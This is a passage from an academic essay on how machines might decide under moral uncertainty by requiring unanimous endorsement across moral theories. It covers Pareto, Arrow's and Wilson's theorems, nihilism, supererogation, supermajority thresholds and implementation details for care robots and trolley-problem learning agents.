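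People can also agree on a procedure for spurious reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters favour an amendment and others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Both sides therefore support a rule that requires a two-thirds majority. Advocates of rival moral theories might likewise approve a machine's voting method because each expects to win.

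Even agreement on a forecast can be misleading if the forecasters have different information. Mongin imagines two people who each privately draw a ball from an urn and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people happen to draw one. Each thinks the other probably drew a black ball, so each gives only a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn was even. An observer who hears both of them call an even number unlikely can work out that both drew white, so the number was even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that Gilboa and colleagues' restricted condition can require a choice that everyone would reject after pooling their information. A machine that follows the unanimous-endorsement rule therefore needs a forecast based on all its information, and should use that forecast under every theory.

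### Contraction consistency

With a shared forecast and fixed credences, a method may respect unanimity and still violate Pareto on larger menus. Under the strict reading, however, it can violate weak Pareto only if it also violates contraction consistency, the condition that an option chosen from a large menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Suppose every theory ranks *x* above *y*, but the agent chooses *y* from a menu that contains both. Contraction consistency then requires the agent to still choose *y* when *x* and *y* are the only options, which the strict reading forbids because every theory endorses only *x*.

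1. By contraction consistency, the agent would also choose *y* if *x* and *y* were the only options.
2. On that smaller menu, every theory ranks *x* first.
3. The strict reading therefore requires the agent to choose *x* from the smaller menu, which contradicts step 1.

So the agent never chooses *y* when *x* is available, as weak Pareto requires. The same steps lead from the broad reading to strong Pareto.

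Successive elimination avoids this conclusion by violating contraction consistency. It chose *y* from the four options but would choose *x* if only *x* and *y* were available.

Step 2 assumes that the theories rank *x* and *y* in the same order whatever else is on the menu, but some theories may not. A theory of good manners might rank a medium slice of cake above a small one when a large slice is also available, but reverse the order when the medium slice is the largest left. Such a theory's ranking on the smaller menu doesn't show how it ranks the same options on the larger one. The proof also requires the agent to follow the rule on every menu, including pairs it may never face. A designer who cares only about the menus that occur could reject that assumption, but would then have to know in advance which menus will occur.

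Given the proof, Szabo and Modgil's method couldn't have violated Pareto while satisfying the weaker rule. Each room's score depends only on that room's own values and credences, so removing other options from the menu never changes which remaining option scores highest, and the method satisfies contraction consistency. The bonus for legal options worked the same way. If a method that scores each option separately and picks the highest violates weak Pareto on a large menu, it also violates the strict reading on some pair.

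One of Ecoffet and Lehman's methods may be another example. In Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes to cast for or against any action, and the program weights these votes by credence. The theories vote strategically until they reach an equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own votes. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not formally proved, that Nash voting violates Pareto but satisfies a condition they call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, adding an action to the menu should never make the agent switch from one old action to another. For an agent that always chooses exactly one action, this is the same as contraction consistency.

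If they are right, and the theories' rankings stay fixed, Nash voting must sometimes reject a unanimous favourite. For example, suppose three theories have equal credence and all rank *a* above *b*, but each spends its whole budget on *b*. No theory can change the result alone, because the other two would outvote it, so the three are in equilibrium and the program chooses *b*. The theories would have to coordinate very badly for this to happen, but the definition of an equilibrium allows it.

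Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, variance voting, has the opposite combination of properties. It satisfies Pareto but not contraction consistency. It is the version of normalisation that equalises variance, used here with fixed credences. In their test case, a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Suppose five people are on the main track. A utilitarian theory values diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −5, while a deontological theory values them at −1 and 0. With only these two options, rescaling makes the gap between their values 2 on both theories, so an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism diverts.

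Now suppose the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" event, which is worth −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Both theories rank it last, but it greatly increases the variance of the utilitarian values. After rescaling, the gap between the other two options shrinks to about 0.03 on the utilitarian theory, compared with 0.22 on the deontological one, so the agent now does nothing and lets the trolley hit the five. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in agents they trained, using a variance averaged over many situations.

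So Pareto does not require contraction consistency. But the case shows that without it, whether five people are hit can depend on the presence of an option that no theory would ever choose. Anyone who keeps the weaker rule and rejects Pareto has to accept some dependence on the menu of options, though it need not be this bad.

### Independence and Arrow's theorem

A method satisfies Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives if its overall ranking of any two options depends only on how the theories rank those two. Here the menu stays the same and the theories' rankings vary. Ecoffet and Lehman use the same name for a different condition.

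Given this condition, the strict reading also implies weak Pareto, provided that the method produces an overall ranking for every possible combination of the theories' rankings. The strict reading requires a unanimous favourite to rank above every other option overall. Suppose again that every theory ranks *x* above *y*.

1. Change each theory's ranking by moving *x* to the top and leaving the other options in order.
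2. Every theory now ranks *x* first, so by the strict reading *x* comes above *y* in the overall ranking.
3. The change has not affected how any theory ranks *x* against *y*. By independence, *x* must therefore have been above *y* overall before the change too.

For example, when no nurse is on duty, both of the care robot's theories prefer asking again without scolding to asking again and scolding, but the strict reading alone does not require the robot to rank them that way. If both theories had ranked asking without scolding first, the robot would have had to rank it above asking and scolding under the rule. By independence, it must rank the two in the same order in the actual case.

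The proof requires a method that can handle every possible combination of rankings. Each of the care robot's theories gives only one ranking in this situation, but the other combinations matter because a robot faces many situations, and the same theories will rank the options in many different ways. Its designer usually can't predict which combinations will arise, although some may be impossible for closely related theories.

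Arrow's theorem requires the same range of rankings. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2021) states it for methods that turn any combination of rankings of three or more options into a single overall ranking. All the rankings must be complete, meaning that they compare every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that if *x* is at least as high as *y* and *y* is at least as high as *z*, then *x* is at least as high as *z*. If such a method satisfies weak Pareto and independence, it has a dictator, which here means a theory whose strict preferences the overall ranking always copies, however the other theories rank the options.

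The strict reading and independence together imply weak Pareto, so they also imply a dictator. Replacing Pareto with the weaker rule therefore does not help designers avoid dictatorship while keeping Arrow's other conditions. They would also have to let the method reject unanimous favourites.

Credences do not help, because the theorem applies whatever fixed weights a method gives the theories. If the method meets the other conditions, it will still have a dictator. My Favourite Theory is a dictatorship of this kind when the credences are fixed. That may be acceptable to someone with 95% credence in her favourite theory, but it is harder to accept when the favourite has 34% and two others have 33% each.

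### Wilson's theorem

Dropping unanimity altogether hardly helps, as Robert Wilson showed in 1972. Holliday and Kelley state a version of the result, which they credit to Wilson and to earlier work by Murakami. It replaces Pareto with the much weaker condition that, for any two options, some combination of the theories' rankings leads the method to rank the first above the second. If a method satisfies this condition and independence, and still produces complete and transitive rankings, it has either a dictator or an inverse dictator, a theory whose strict preferences the overall ranking always reverses.

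*Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (2009) shows that when rankings contain no ties, only 2*n* methods are left for *n* theories. The care robot's three theories give six methods, three that each copy one theory and three that each turn one upside down. The unanimous-endorsement rule excludes the methods that turn a theory upside down, because they would rank a unanimous favourite last. The other three are the dictatorships in Arrow's theorem.

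If theories can rank options equally, the result is slightly less restrictive. A dictator then settles only the pairs it ranks strictly, and other theories may influence the rest. For example, the robot could always follow the duty theory and use the welfare theory only to break ties. This rule satisfies independence and, if there are only two theories, strong Pareto. But the welfare theory would have no influence whenever the duty theory ranked one option above the other, however slight the difference.

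Wilson showed that without even the weak replacement condition, the options divide into groups. Each group has a dictator or an inverse dictator, and the order of options from different groups is fixed regardless of how the theories rank them. For instance, a robot might rank every legal option above every illegal one and follow the duty theory within each group. It would then reject an illegal option that every theory ranked first.

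### What a defender of the weaker rule must give up

Someone who accepts the unanimous-endorsement rule but rejects Pareto must give up contraction consistency, unless the theories' rankings change with the menu or the rule applies only to some menus. If their method must also produce an overall ranking for every combination of the theories' rankings, it will violate Arrow's independence condition too.

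There are good reasons to give up independence. Holliday and Kelley compare two cases, which can be read as involving three theories with equal credence. In the first, two theories rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and the third ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*. In the second, the rankings are *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*. The same two theories rank *a* above *b* in both cases. It seems reasonable to rank *a* above *b* overall in the first case. In the second, each option beats one of the others by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so by symmetry there is no reason to prefer *a* to *b*. Holliday and Kelley think independence is mistaken in requiring the same verdict in both cases. They propose letting the lead one option needs over another depend on the rest of the rankings.

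But once a designer has given up independence, Arrow's theorem is no longer a reason to give up Pareto. The Borda rule and Copeland's method both satisfy weak Pareto without a dictator. The designer needs some other reason, such as saving computation, to let a method choose dominated options.

Two other ways of avoiding a dictator also preserve Pareto. One is to let the overall ranking be incomplete. For example, a robot could rank one option at least as high as another only when every theory does. Holliday and Kelley note that such rules satisfy independence and transitivity, and that they may suit small committees that value unanimity. But the robot could not rank any two options on which the theories had opposite preferences, so it would need another way to choose between them.

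The other approach is to compare the theories' values, which Arrow's theorem assumes cannot be done. If the theories share a unit, a method can add up their values, weighted by fixed credences, and the overall comparison of two options then depends only on the values of those two. This method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, satisfies Pareto and a value-based version of independence. It requires an exchange rate between theories, which even total and average utilitarianism do not supply.

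## Which theories must agree

The unanimous-endorsement rule requires a list of the theories that must agree, though it doesn't require an exchange rate between them. The longer the list, the less often the rule applies, because any theory on it can block a recommendation. Suppose each theory has a 90% chance of endorsing a particular option, independently of the others. The chance that all of them endorse it is about 35% with ten theories and about 0.5% with fifty. Real theories share many judgments, so they should agree more often than this, but a single eccentric theory can still prevent unanimity.

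The most natural option is to require agreement from every theory in which the agent has any credence. Regularity, a principle to which Tarsney is sympathetic, makes this unworkable. Under regularity, a rational agent gives every claim a probability strictly between 0 and 1 unless the claim is a logical truth or falsehood. Such an agent has some credence, however tiny, in the theory that torturing babies for fun is always obligatory. If that theory has to agree, the rule can't recommend refraining from torturing a baby for fun.

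### Short lists and near-copies

A short list makes agreement easier but weakens the argument from certainty, which assumed that the true theory was on the list. If the agent's credences in the listed theories add up to 0.7, she can be only 70% sure that one of them is true. An option that ranks first on all of them therefore has at least a 70% chance of being the best, and possibly more, since some of the omitted theories may rank it first too.

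A short list can also make support look broader than it is. Suppose a hospital's list contains Kant's ethics and four versions of utilitarianism that differ only about animals. If all five require the care robot to be honest with a patient, the four utilitarian verdicts amount to one, because those versions give the same verdict on any choice that affects only people. The robot should be honest whether we count five theories or two, but saying that "five theories agree" overstates the support.

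The recommendation itself doesn't depend on how one counts theories, which is an advantage over My Favourite Theory. Under that method, splitting utilitarianism into ten versions made egoism the favourite. Gustafsson, replying to MacAskill's similar example about versions of prioritarianism, argues that if the versions obviously belong together, there must be a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. The unanimous-endorsement rule needs no such grouping, because splitting a theory into versions that agree about the menu adds no vetoes.

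Versions of a theory that rank policies differently do add vetoes. Suppose one policy would give two people well-being of 4 and 49, and another would give them 16 each. Utilitarianism ranks the first policy higher, by 53 to 32. A prioritarian theory that adds up the square roots of people's well-being agrees, by 9 to 8. But one that adds up the logarithms ranks the second policy higher, by about 5.5 to 5.3. So the theories agree on the first policy if the designer includes only the square-root version of prioritarianism, but not if she also includes the logarithmic version.

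For such cases, Gustafsson suggests a test that he and Torpman proposed for My Favourite Theory. Two theories count as versions of one only if the agent is certain never to face a choice where they prescribe different acts. The two prioritarian theories fail this test, so the designer should list them separately or have a reason for leaving one out.

### Indifferent theories and the argument for vegetarianism

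Jane's choice between foie gras and risotto belongs to a much-discussed family of cases. As Tarsney describes them, an agent has two options, one that seems clearly permissible and one that may be seriously wrong. Philosophers have argued on this basis against eating meat and against abortion, since avoiding either seems to carry little or no moral risk. Dan Moller calls this an "asymmetry" of moral risk.

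In the simplest version, one theory forbids meat and the other is indifferent, so the rule selects the risotto on the broad reading but not on the strict one.

This assumes that Jane would enjoy the two dishes equally. If she would enjoy the foie gras more, she has a prudential reason to order it. A theory that gives animals no moral weight and counts all her reasons will then rank the foie gras first, and the broad reading fails too. MacAskill has made this objection to dominance arguments, and Tarsney accepts it for both meat and abortion. The objection is stronger for abortion, because a woman's reasons for ending a pregnancy are usually much weightier than a preference for one dish over another.

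Maximising expected choiceworthiness may still favour the risotto. Suppose the extra enjoyment is worth 1 on the second theory, and on the first theory the wrong outweighs the enjoyment by 10. If the theories share a unit, the risotto has the higher expected choiceworthiness once credence in the first theory exceeds one in eleven. The unanimous-endorsement rule ignores the sizes of these gaps, so it can't favour the risotto on this basis.

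If the theories ranked options only by moral reasons, the second theory would be indifferent again, and the rule would select the risotto. Tarsney considers a dominance principle restricted in this way and points out that it would require people to avoid every such moral risk, however great the sacrifice. He calls the principle controversial, to say the least, and thinks reasonable agents will have some credence in views that reject it. The risotto still seems to be Jane's morally best option, but this leaves open whether she ought to order it overall.

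The restriction helps less when a machine plans Jane's meals. For the machine, her enjoyment is another individual's well-being, which most moral theories count, rather than a prudential reason. A theory that gives animals no weight would therefore rank the foie gras first on moral grounds, and the machine would get no recommendation.

Some theories don't compare the options, which is different from ranking them equally. A theory that consists only of duties to keep promises and avoid deception, for example, doesn't compare the two dishes. A designer could treat this as a tie or leave the theory out of that choice. If she leaves it out, the theory that forbids meat is the only one left, and even the strict reading selects the risotto. But a theory with 1% credence could then decide the choice alone whenever the theories with the other 99% didn't compare the options. That is harmless if those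 theories really give no reason against either dish, but more worrying if the comparison is missing because whoever wrote the program never thought about animals.

### Setting nihilism aside

In the most extreme case, almost all of the agent's credence is in a theory that makes no option better than any other. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argues that an agent should set such theories aside when deciding what to do, however probable they are. He imagines having 1% credence in a theory on which he should send a runaway trolley to the left, and 99% in nihilism. The first theory gives him some reason to send it left and nihilism gives him no reason to send it right, so he should send it left.

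According to Tarsney's *Rejecting Supererogationism* (2018), Ross distinguishes two kinds of theory on which no option is better than another. On a "uniform" theory, all options are equally good. On a "nihilistic" theory, good and bad are illusions, so no two options are even equally good. As with the care robot, a nihilistic theory blocks both readings unless ties are defined in Broome's way, in which case it blocks only the strict reading.

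For Jane's dinner, with one theory that forbids meat, the possibilities are:

| The second theory | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the dishes equally | No recommendation | Risotto |
| Ranks the foie gras higher because she would enjoy it more | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| Doesn't compare the dishes, so the designer leaves it out | Risotto | Risotto |
| Ranks all options equally | No recommendation | Risotto |
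| Ranks nothing, not even as equal | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| Ranks nothing, with ties defined in Broome's way | No recommendation | Risotto |

Ross also considers theories on which a choice matters only a little. He compares theories by their probability and by their "disparity", the difference between the value of the best option and the average value of the others. A uniform theory has a disparity of zero in any unit, so an agent can ignore it without knowing how its values compare with those of other theories. If the disparity is small but not zero, the agent has to compare it with the disparities of the other theories, which requires a common unit.

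*The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013), MacAskill's reply to Ross, argues that Ross's principle conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to the kind of cycle that affected O, P and Q. The paper also raises a problem for maximising expected choiceworthiness. If one theory assigns an option no value, not even zero, the option's expected choiceworthiness is undefined, so the rule's rivals can't simply include nihilism either.

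Tarsney thinks Broome's definition removes the cycles, but he finds another objection more worrying. On one form of nihilism, only fundamental physical things exist, so there are no reasons or obligations, and no claim about what anyone should do is true. A dominance principle is such a claim, so an agent who is 99% confident in this kind of nihilism can have at most 1% confidence in the principle she would use to set it aside.

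Ross avoids the objection by considering only nihilists who accept that it would be rational to act on moral reasons if one believed in them. Tarsney doubts that many plausible forms of nihilism include this concession. He thinks the best answer available is that some principles of rationality apply to people whether or not they believe them. Otherwise, as Weatherson argues, an agent unsure of one principle would need a second for handling that uncertainty, then a third, and so on. A machine can follow the unanimous-endorsement rule without believing it, but its designer still needs a reason to build the rule in.

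An agent can also have something to lose by ignoring nihilism. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) points out that someone can doubt that there are moral facts without doubting that there are facts about rationality. If morality is an illusion but prudence isn't, Jane still has a reason to order the dish she would enjoy more. Ross's argument works best when the agent has no other reason to prefer the option that morality, if it exists, condemns.

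### Acts beyond duty

Tarsney applies similar reasoning to supererogation. In his example, someone can spend $500 on a new television or donate it to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people. She is sure that donating is good but unsure whether it is obligatory. Buying the television may therefore be wrong, whereas donating is at least as good on every view she takes seriously. Tarsney concludes that rationality requires her to donate, even if she thinks she very likely has no duty to.

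The argument works only if donating is at least as good overall, not just morally. Tarsney thinks this is true of ordinary generosity. His example of generosity that goes too far is Ned and Maude Flanders in *The Simpsons*, who send a stranger off in Ned's best suit and promise to sleep on card tables if he ever wants their bedroom. Their behaviour may be morally admirable but unreasonable overall.

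Two other kinds of theory can block the donation. On the first, the donation and the television are incomparable, which doesn't count as a tie even on Broome's definition. The second is ethical egoism, on which giving money away is worse than keeping it. Tarsney, who credits this objection to Samuel Kerstein, thinks many people have very little credence in egoism, but under the unanimous-endorsement rule even that much is enough to block the donation.

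Tarsney's argument is stronger when the agent is choosing between two gifts. A billionaire usually gives $1 million a year to an art museum, and a friend suggests a life-saving health programme in a poor country instead. Both gifts cost her the same, so egoism should give her no reason to prefer either. Many other theories rank the health programme higher, and Tarsney thinks it very implausible that choosing it would be wrong. He concludes that she should switch if she hasn't promised the money to the museum.

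Supererogation can also make an option's value depend on whether the agent chooses it. On a view that Tarsney takes from Joseph Raz, people sometimes have permission to set certain reasons aside. If the agent buys the television, she sets aside her reason to donate, and the balance of reasons favours the television. If she donates, the balance favours donating. So even someone who is sure that donating is optional can't say in advance which option her reasons will support.

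Tarsney solves this by assuming that she chooses each option in turn and comparing the options under each assumption. If she donates, every theory she takes seriously supports her choice, but if she buys the television, her choice is still wrong according to the theory that makes donating a duty. He therefore says she should donate. A designer who used such theories would have to compute their rankings once for each option the machine might choose.

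When the agent can choose how much to give, Tarsney's argument leads him to suggest giving until a further donation might be worse overall, which the unanimous-endorsement rule doesn't support. Suppose a family can give nothing, $1,000, $10,000 or $40,000 a year. Utilitarianism ranks the largest gift first. A common-sense theory ranks $10,000 first and $1,000 second, because the largest gift would do too much harm to the family's own children. Both theories rank $1,000 above nothing and $10,000 above $1,000, so Pareto across theories excludes the two smallest amounts. But the theories rank different amounts first, so the unanimous-endorsement rule gives no recommendation and doesn't exclude even giving nothing.

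Tarsney notices that dominance arguments mostly favour utilitarian conclusions. Utilitarianism makes nearly every choice a matter of obligation, whereas other theories often leave people free to choose. If an agent has any credence in utilitarianism, her theories can't unanimously recommend an option that produces less well-being than another. But a theory that is indifferent between those options doesn't prevent the rule from recommending the one that utilitarianism ranks higher. On the broad reading, a theory that ranks everything therefore has more influence than one that ranks very little, whatever the agent's credence in each.

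### Requiring only a large majority

Since regularity makes complete agreement almost impossible, Tarsney concludes that dominance reasoning isn't enough on its own. He treats it as an approximation to a more general method, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness. The less likely the television is to be better than the donation, the more confident one can be that the correct method, whatever it is, will favour donating.

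The accuracy of the approximation depends on the stakes. Suppose theories with 99% of the credence rank *a* above *b* by one unit, and the rest rank *b* above *a*. Then *a* has the higher expected choiceworthiness as long as the gap on the remaining theories is less than 99 units. An agent that can't compare units across theories can't check this, so if it ignores the last 1%, it may be ignoring a theory on which *a* is a catastrophe.

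A designer might accept that risk and let the rule apply whenever theories with at least two-thirds of the credence endorse the same option. But the rule's pairwise choices can then form a cycle, as Holliday and Kelley's rankings show. Three theories with equal credence rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, so two of the three rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A.

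When only two options are available, the rule therefore selects A over B, B over C, and C over A. An agent that starts with C would exchange it for B, then B for A, then A for C. If it pays a small fee for each exchange, it ends up with C again after paying three fees. When all three options are available, each has only a third of the credence behind it, so the rule gives no recommendation.

A higher threshold makes cycles rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Ten equally credible theories could rank ten options in the same circular order, with each theory's ranking starting one place further along than the last. Nine of the ten theories would then support each step of a ten-step cycle. Gustafsson makes a similar point against the idea that theories with minuscule credence should never determine a decision. He compares this idea to supermajority voting, which leads to the same paradoxes as majority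 voting, but less often.

However, a cycle at a high threshold needs many options. If every theory strictly ranks the options in a cycle, each must reject at least one step, because otherwise its ranking would be circular. The credence against each step, summed over the cycle, is therefore at least 100%. In a cycle of four, at least one step must have 25% or more of the credence against it. A robot that always chooses among the same four options can therefore use any threshold above 75% without going in a circle, if its theories and credences stay fixed. With a threshold of 90%, a cycle needs at least ten options, and with 99%, at least a hundred.

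Unanimous rankings can't form a cycle. If every theory ranks A above B and B above C, then every theory ranks A above C, so none ranks C above A. The same reasoning applies to longer cycles.

Another approach is to drop every theory that has less than, say, 1% credence and require all the others to agree. This can't produce a cycle while the credences stay fixed, because the remaining theories have to be unanimous. But the result depends on how the designer divides up theories. If she splits a theory with 5% credence into ten equally credible versions, each has 0.5%, and the rule drops them all even if they agree about every choice the machine will face.

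| What the rule requires | Can a theory with tiny credence block it? | Can choices between pairs form a cycle? | Does splitting a theory into agreeing versions matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every theory with any credence agrees | Yes | No | No |
| Theories with two-thirds of the credence agree | Not on its own, except at the threshold | Yes | No |
| Every theory with at least 1% credence agrees | No | No | Yes |

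The threshold on total credence seems the better repair for a machine with a few fixed options, since a designer can set it high enough to prevent cycles. A fixed list of theories is safer when new options keep appearing, but someone has to defend how it divides theories. Both repairs give up the certainty that made unanimity attractive and need at least rough credences.

### Who writes the list

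Robinson asks how an imaginary "AI Decider", a general-purpose decision-making system, should act when the people it affects disagree about morality. She distinguishes three kinds of solution. A moral solution applies a moral theory or set of principles and largely ignores the details of the disagreement. A compromise solution feeds people's views into a fair procedure, such as a vote. An epistemic solution treats their views as evidence about which moral claims are true.

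The moral, compromise and epistemic solutions could each supply a different list of theories for the unanimous-endorsement rule. A moral solution might include only theories that respect human rights. Under a compromise solution, everyone affected might nominate a theory, and then one person with unusual views could block every recommendation. An epistemic solution would keep the theories with the most evidence, however few people held them. Robinson warns that a popular vote on moral theories might produce an inaccurate "folk morality", much as a vote on physics would produce "folk physics". She also notes that people often disagree about what counts as good evidence in ethics, which is a problem for the epistemic solution.

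Robinson sees the search for principles that everyone accepts as a useful first step but not a complete solution. Even if everyone agreed that the machine should be a consequentialist, they would probably disagree about which version it should follow. The unanimous-endorsement rule requires less agreement, because the theories only need to agree on the best option in a particular choice. But it too needs another method for cases where they disagree.

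The rule also can't be used to decide which theories belong on the list. If people disagree about which to include, the designer could use a list only if everyone endorses it, but she would still have to decide who counts as "everyone". Robinson sets that question aside by assuming that we already know whom the machine affects and that each of them has equal weight.

Robinson shows that people can disagree both about what is right and about how to settle that disagreement. Some people think a law requiring seat belts is a moral duty because it would save lives, while others find it repugnant because it limits freedom. A machine could be unsure who is right but still be sure that a vote is the right way to settle the matter. If people also disagree about voting, the machine needs a further rule to deal with that disagreement. However many levels of disagreement there are, she argues, the machine's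 designers have to choose a starting point without complete agreement or certainty.

She proposes making these choices in whatever way minimises moral risk, which depends on both the chance of being morally wrong and how much is at stake. Her example of a very small moral risk is choosing an option that every plausible theory permits. This supports the idea behind the unanimous-endorsement rule, but somebody still has to decide which theories are plausible.

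Thinking about moral risk does help with borderline theories. Adding one to the list can block a recommendation or, on the broad reading, narrow it to fewer options, but it can never make the rule recommend an option that it didn't recommend before. Leaving a theory out can introduce a new recommendation, as when two strongly egalitarian theories required levelling down because nobody had included a prioritarian one. The designer should therefore include borderline theories if the machine can safely wait or consult a person. FROBO can't wait while two rooms are burning, so if the theories on its list never agreed, the whole decision would be left to its backup method.

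## Applying the rule in a machine

The check for unanimity is only one step in a longer procedure. A machine could work through it in this order:

1. List the available options, including waiting, doing nothing and asking a person wherever these are real possibilities.
2. Forecast the results of each option, once, for all the theories.
3. Obtain each theory's ranking of the options, using that forecast.
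4. Check whether any option is best, or tied for best, on every theory.
5. If there is such an option, choose it. Otherwise, pass the decision to a fallback method.
6. Record the options, the forecast, the rankings and whether unanimity or the fallback settled the choice.

If a nurse is on duty, the care robot finds at step 4 that all three theories rank calling her as the best option, so it calls her. If no nurse is on duty, the robot has to use its fallback. The record should show whether all three theories agreed or the robot used its fallback, because these are very different explanations to give the patient's family.

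The forecast comes before the rankings so that the theories can't agree merely because of conflicting predictions, as they did about the bridge. The check takes almost no computing, since the program only compares the top entries of a few lists. Most of the difficulty is in the first three steps.

Ties also need care, because whether two acts tie can depend on how the program uses a module's output. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, 2023) describes a system that combines utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics modules by maximising expected choiceworthiness, and discusses two ways to use a module's output. If a module gives one act a 0.8 probability of being wrong and another 0.6, the program can rank the second act higher, or it can apply a cut-off of 0.5 and treat both acts as equally wrong.

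Without a cut-off, exact ties almost never occur, and a meaningless difference of 0.001 can prevent unanimity. But a cut-off also hides some real differences. If all three modules gave one act 0.8 and the other 0.6, the acts could tie on every theory, and the program might choose the one that all three modules rated worse. A program that uses a cut-off should therefore compare the original scores before choosing between tied options.

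### Evaluation, assessment and decision

Baum and Slavkovik divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. In evaluation, the machine identifies the morally relevant features of each option and uses them to compare the options. In assessment, it sorts the options into categories such as permissible and impermissible. In the decision stage, it selects a permissible option and carries it out.

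Their model takes the list of options as given, so step 1 comes before all three stages. Forecasting and ranking belong to evaluation. The strict and broad readings of the rule need only the rankings, so the machine can check for unanimity before it assesses anything. With a version based on permission, it could check only after classifying the options under each theory. Acting or using a fallback belongs to the decision stage.

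One of their examples is a program that moderates social media and has to decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. It considers three features of the picture:

| | Shows a naked child | Is in the public domain | Is historically important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable |
| Leave it up | Unfavourable | Favourable | Favourable |

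A machine could score each option by counting its favourable entries, which gives 2 for leaving the picture up and 1 for removing it. It could instead score each option only by its most decisive feature. If that feature is history for removing the picture and nakedness for leaving it up, both options score negatively and tie.

A designer might treat these two scoring methods as two theories. On the broad reading, the program leaves the picture up because that option is best on one theory and tied for best on the other. On the strict reading, the rule gives no recommendation. If the program by default removes pictures in doubtful cases, the choice of reading alone determines whether people can see this one.

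This illustrates Baum and Slavkovik's argument that combining moral views is itself a moral choice. The argument applies to the unanimous-endorsement rule as much as to a public vote. Someone still has to choose the reading, the options and the fallback, even though the rule can look neutral because it needs no weights.

They also argue that some decisions belong to particular people. Someone who objects to nudity may want her own phone to block such pictures, whatever other people find acceptable. If the moral theories used by the phone covered only the effects of showing a picture, they might all favour showing it, but that would not mean the phone may ignore her settings. The theories would also have to cover her authority over the phone, or the designer would have to treat her settings as a limit on the options.

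### Options missing from the list

The theories can rank only the options that the machine gives them. Suppose the care robot's software initially lists only two ways to respond when the patient refuses her medicine, and the designer then adds others:

| Options on the list | Welfare theory's favourite | Duty and care theories' favourite | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again later; ask again and scold her | Ask again | Ask again | Ask again |
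| The same, plus hiding the dose and dropping the matter | Hide the dose | Drop the matter | None |
| The same, plus calling a nurse | Call a nurse | Call a nurse | Call a nurse |

With the shortest list, every theory supports asking again. But the theories agree only that the robot should not scold her, and they disagree about whether it should keep pressing her at all. With the longest list, they are unanimous once more, this time for an option they all rank above asking again. So leaving out an option can hide a disagreement, and it can also lead the theories to agree on something they all rank below the missing option.

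One remedy is for each theory's module to add the action its theory ranks highest to the list of options before the modules rank the full list. The welfare module would then add hiding the dose, and the false agreement would disappear. This remedy fails if no module can generate the option of calling a nurse, which is a reason to record the whole list so that a person can check it for missing options.

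Filtering out an option has the same effect as omitting it. If a program removes expensive or illegal options before it consults the theories, any unanimity among them applies only to the remaining options. The record should list what the filter removed and why.

### Agents that learn from several theories

In 2021, Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents by trial and error in four small grid worlds, all based on the trolley problem. In the simplest, the agent can divert the trolley towards one bystander by standing on a switch in time. The second adds a large man whom the agent can push in front of the trolley. In the third, a guard protects the man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. The fourth contains the "doomsday" option.

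The agents followed a utilitarian theory, which counts everyone who is harmed, and a deontological theory, which counts only harm that the agent causes. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with one to ten people on the main track. The experiments were exploratory, with only one training run for each variant.

In the second version, the values with five people on the main track are:

| Action | Utilitarian theory | Deontological theory | Average |
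|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

With Nash voting, the agent never chose to divert the trolley, apart from minor artefacts, even though diverting looks like a sensible compromise. Each theory spent its whole budget on its favourite option, so the theory with more credence always won. The same theory also won in the simplest version, however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with one budget for both, the number of people mattered, because a theory could save votes for a second problem with higher stakes.

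With variance voting, the agent chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close. The table shows why in one case. The two columns of values happen to have the same variance, so rescaling doesn't change their relative weight. Diverting has the highest average when the credences are equal.

If the agent has learned the theories' values correctly, variance voting always chooses a unanimous favourite, because it has the highest total whatever positive weights the theories get. Ecoffet and Lehman give an example in which the weights never settle and the agent keeps switching between two actions, but this can happen only where the theories disagree.

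Nash voting offers no such guarantee, since three theories can all vote for an option that none of them favours. The experiments couldn't have revealed this, because they used only two theories at a time. When two theories with unequal credences vote on a single choice, the one with more credence can by itself secure the option they both favour.

These environments also include almost no cases of agreement to test. In the simplest version, the theories endorse the same action only when one person is on the main track. The utilitarian theory is then indifferent, so on the broad reading the rule selects doing nothing.

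The version with the guard is more useful to designers because it shows how a standard training method called Q-learning can go wrong. Agents trained with it often lied and then did not push the man. This is pointless, because the deontological theory counts the lie as a minor wrong and the utilitarian theory is indifferent to it, so the result is worse than doing nothing on one theory and no better on the other. Q-learning calculated the utilitarian value of lying as if the utilitarian theory would also control the next step. Lying therefore won the first vote, even though the deontological theory would win the second and prevent the push.

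Ecoffet and Lehman almost eliminated this behaviour by calculating each action's value on the assumption that the agent would then follow its actual compromise policy. The same mistake could produce false unanimity. A care robot's theories might all endorse unlocking the medicine cabinet, one on the assumption that the robot will then hide a dose in the patient's food, and another that it will return the unused tablets to the pharmacy. The shared forecast in step 2 therefore has to include the machine's later choices.

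### Planning with ranked theories

Kolker and colleagues use rankings of theories instead of credences. The people who approve a system rank its theories by priority, with ties where they have no preference. To choose a plan, the program first discards every plan that another dominates, counting practical cost as a consideration. It then compares the remaining plans using the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection.

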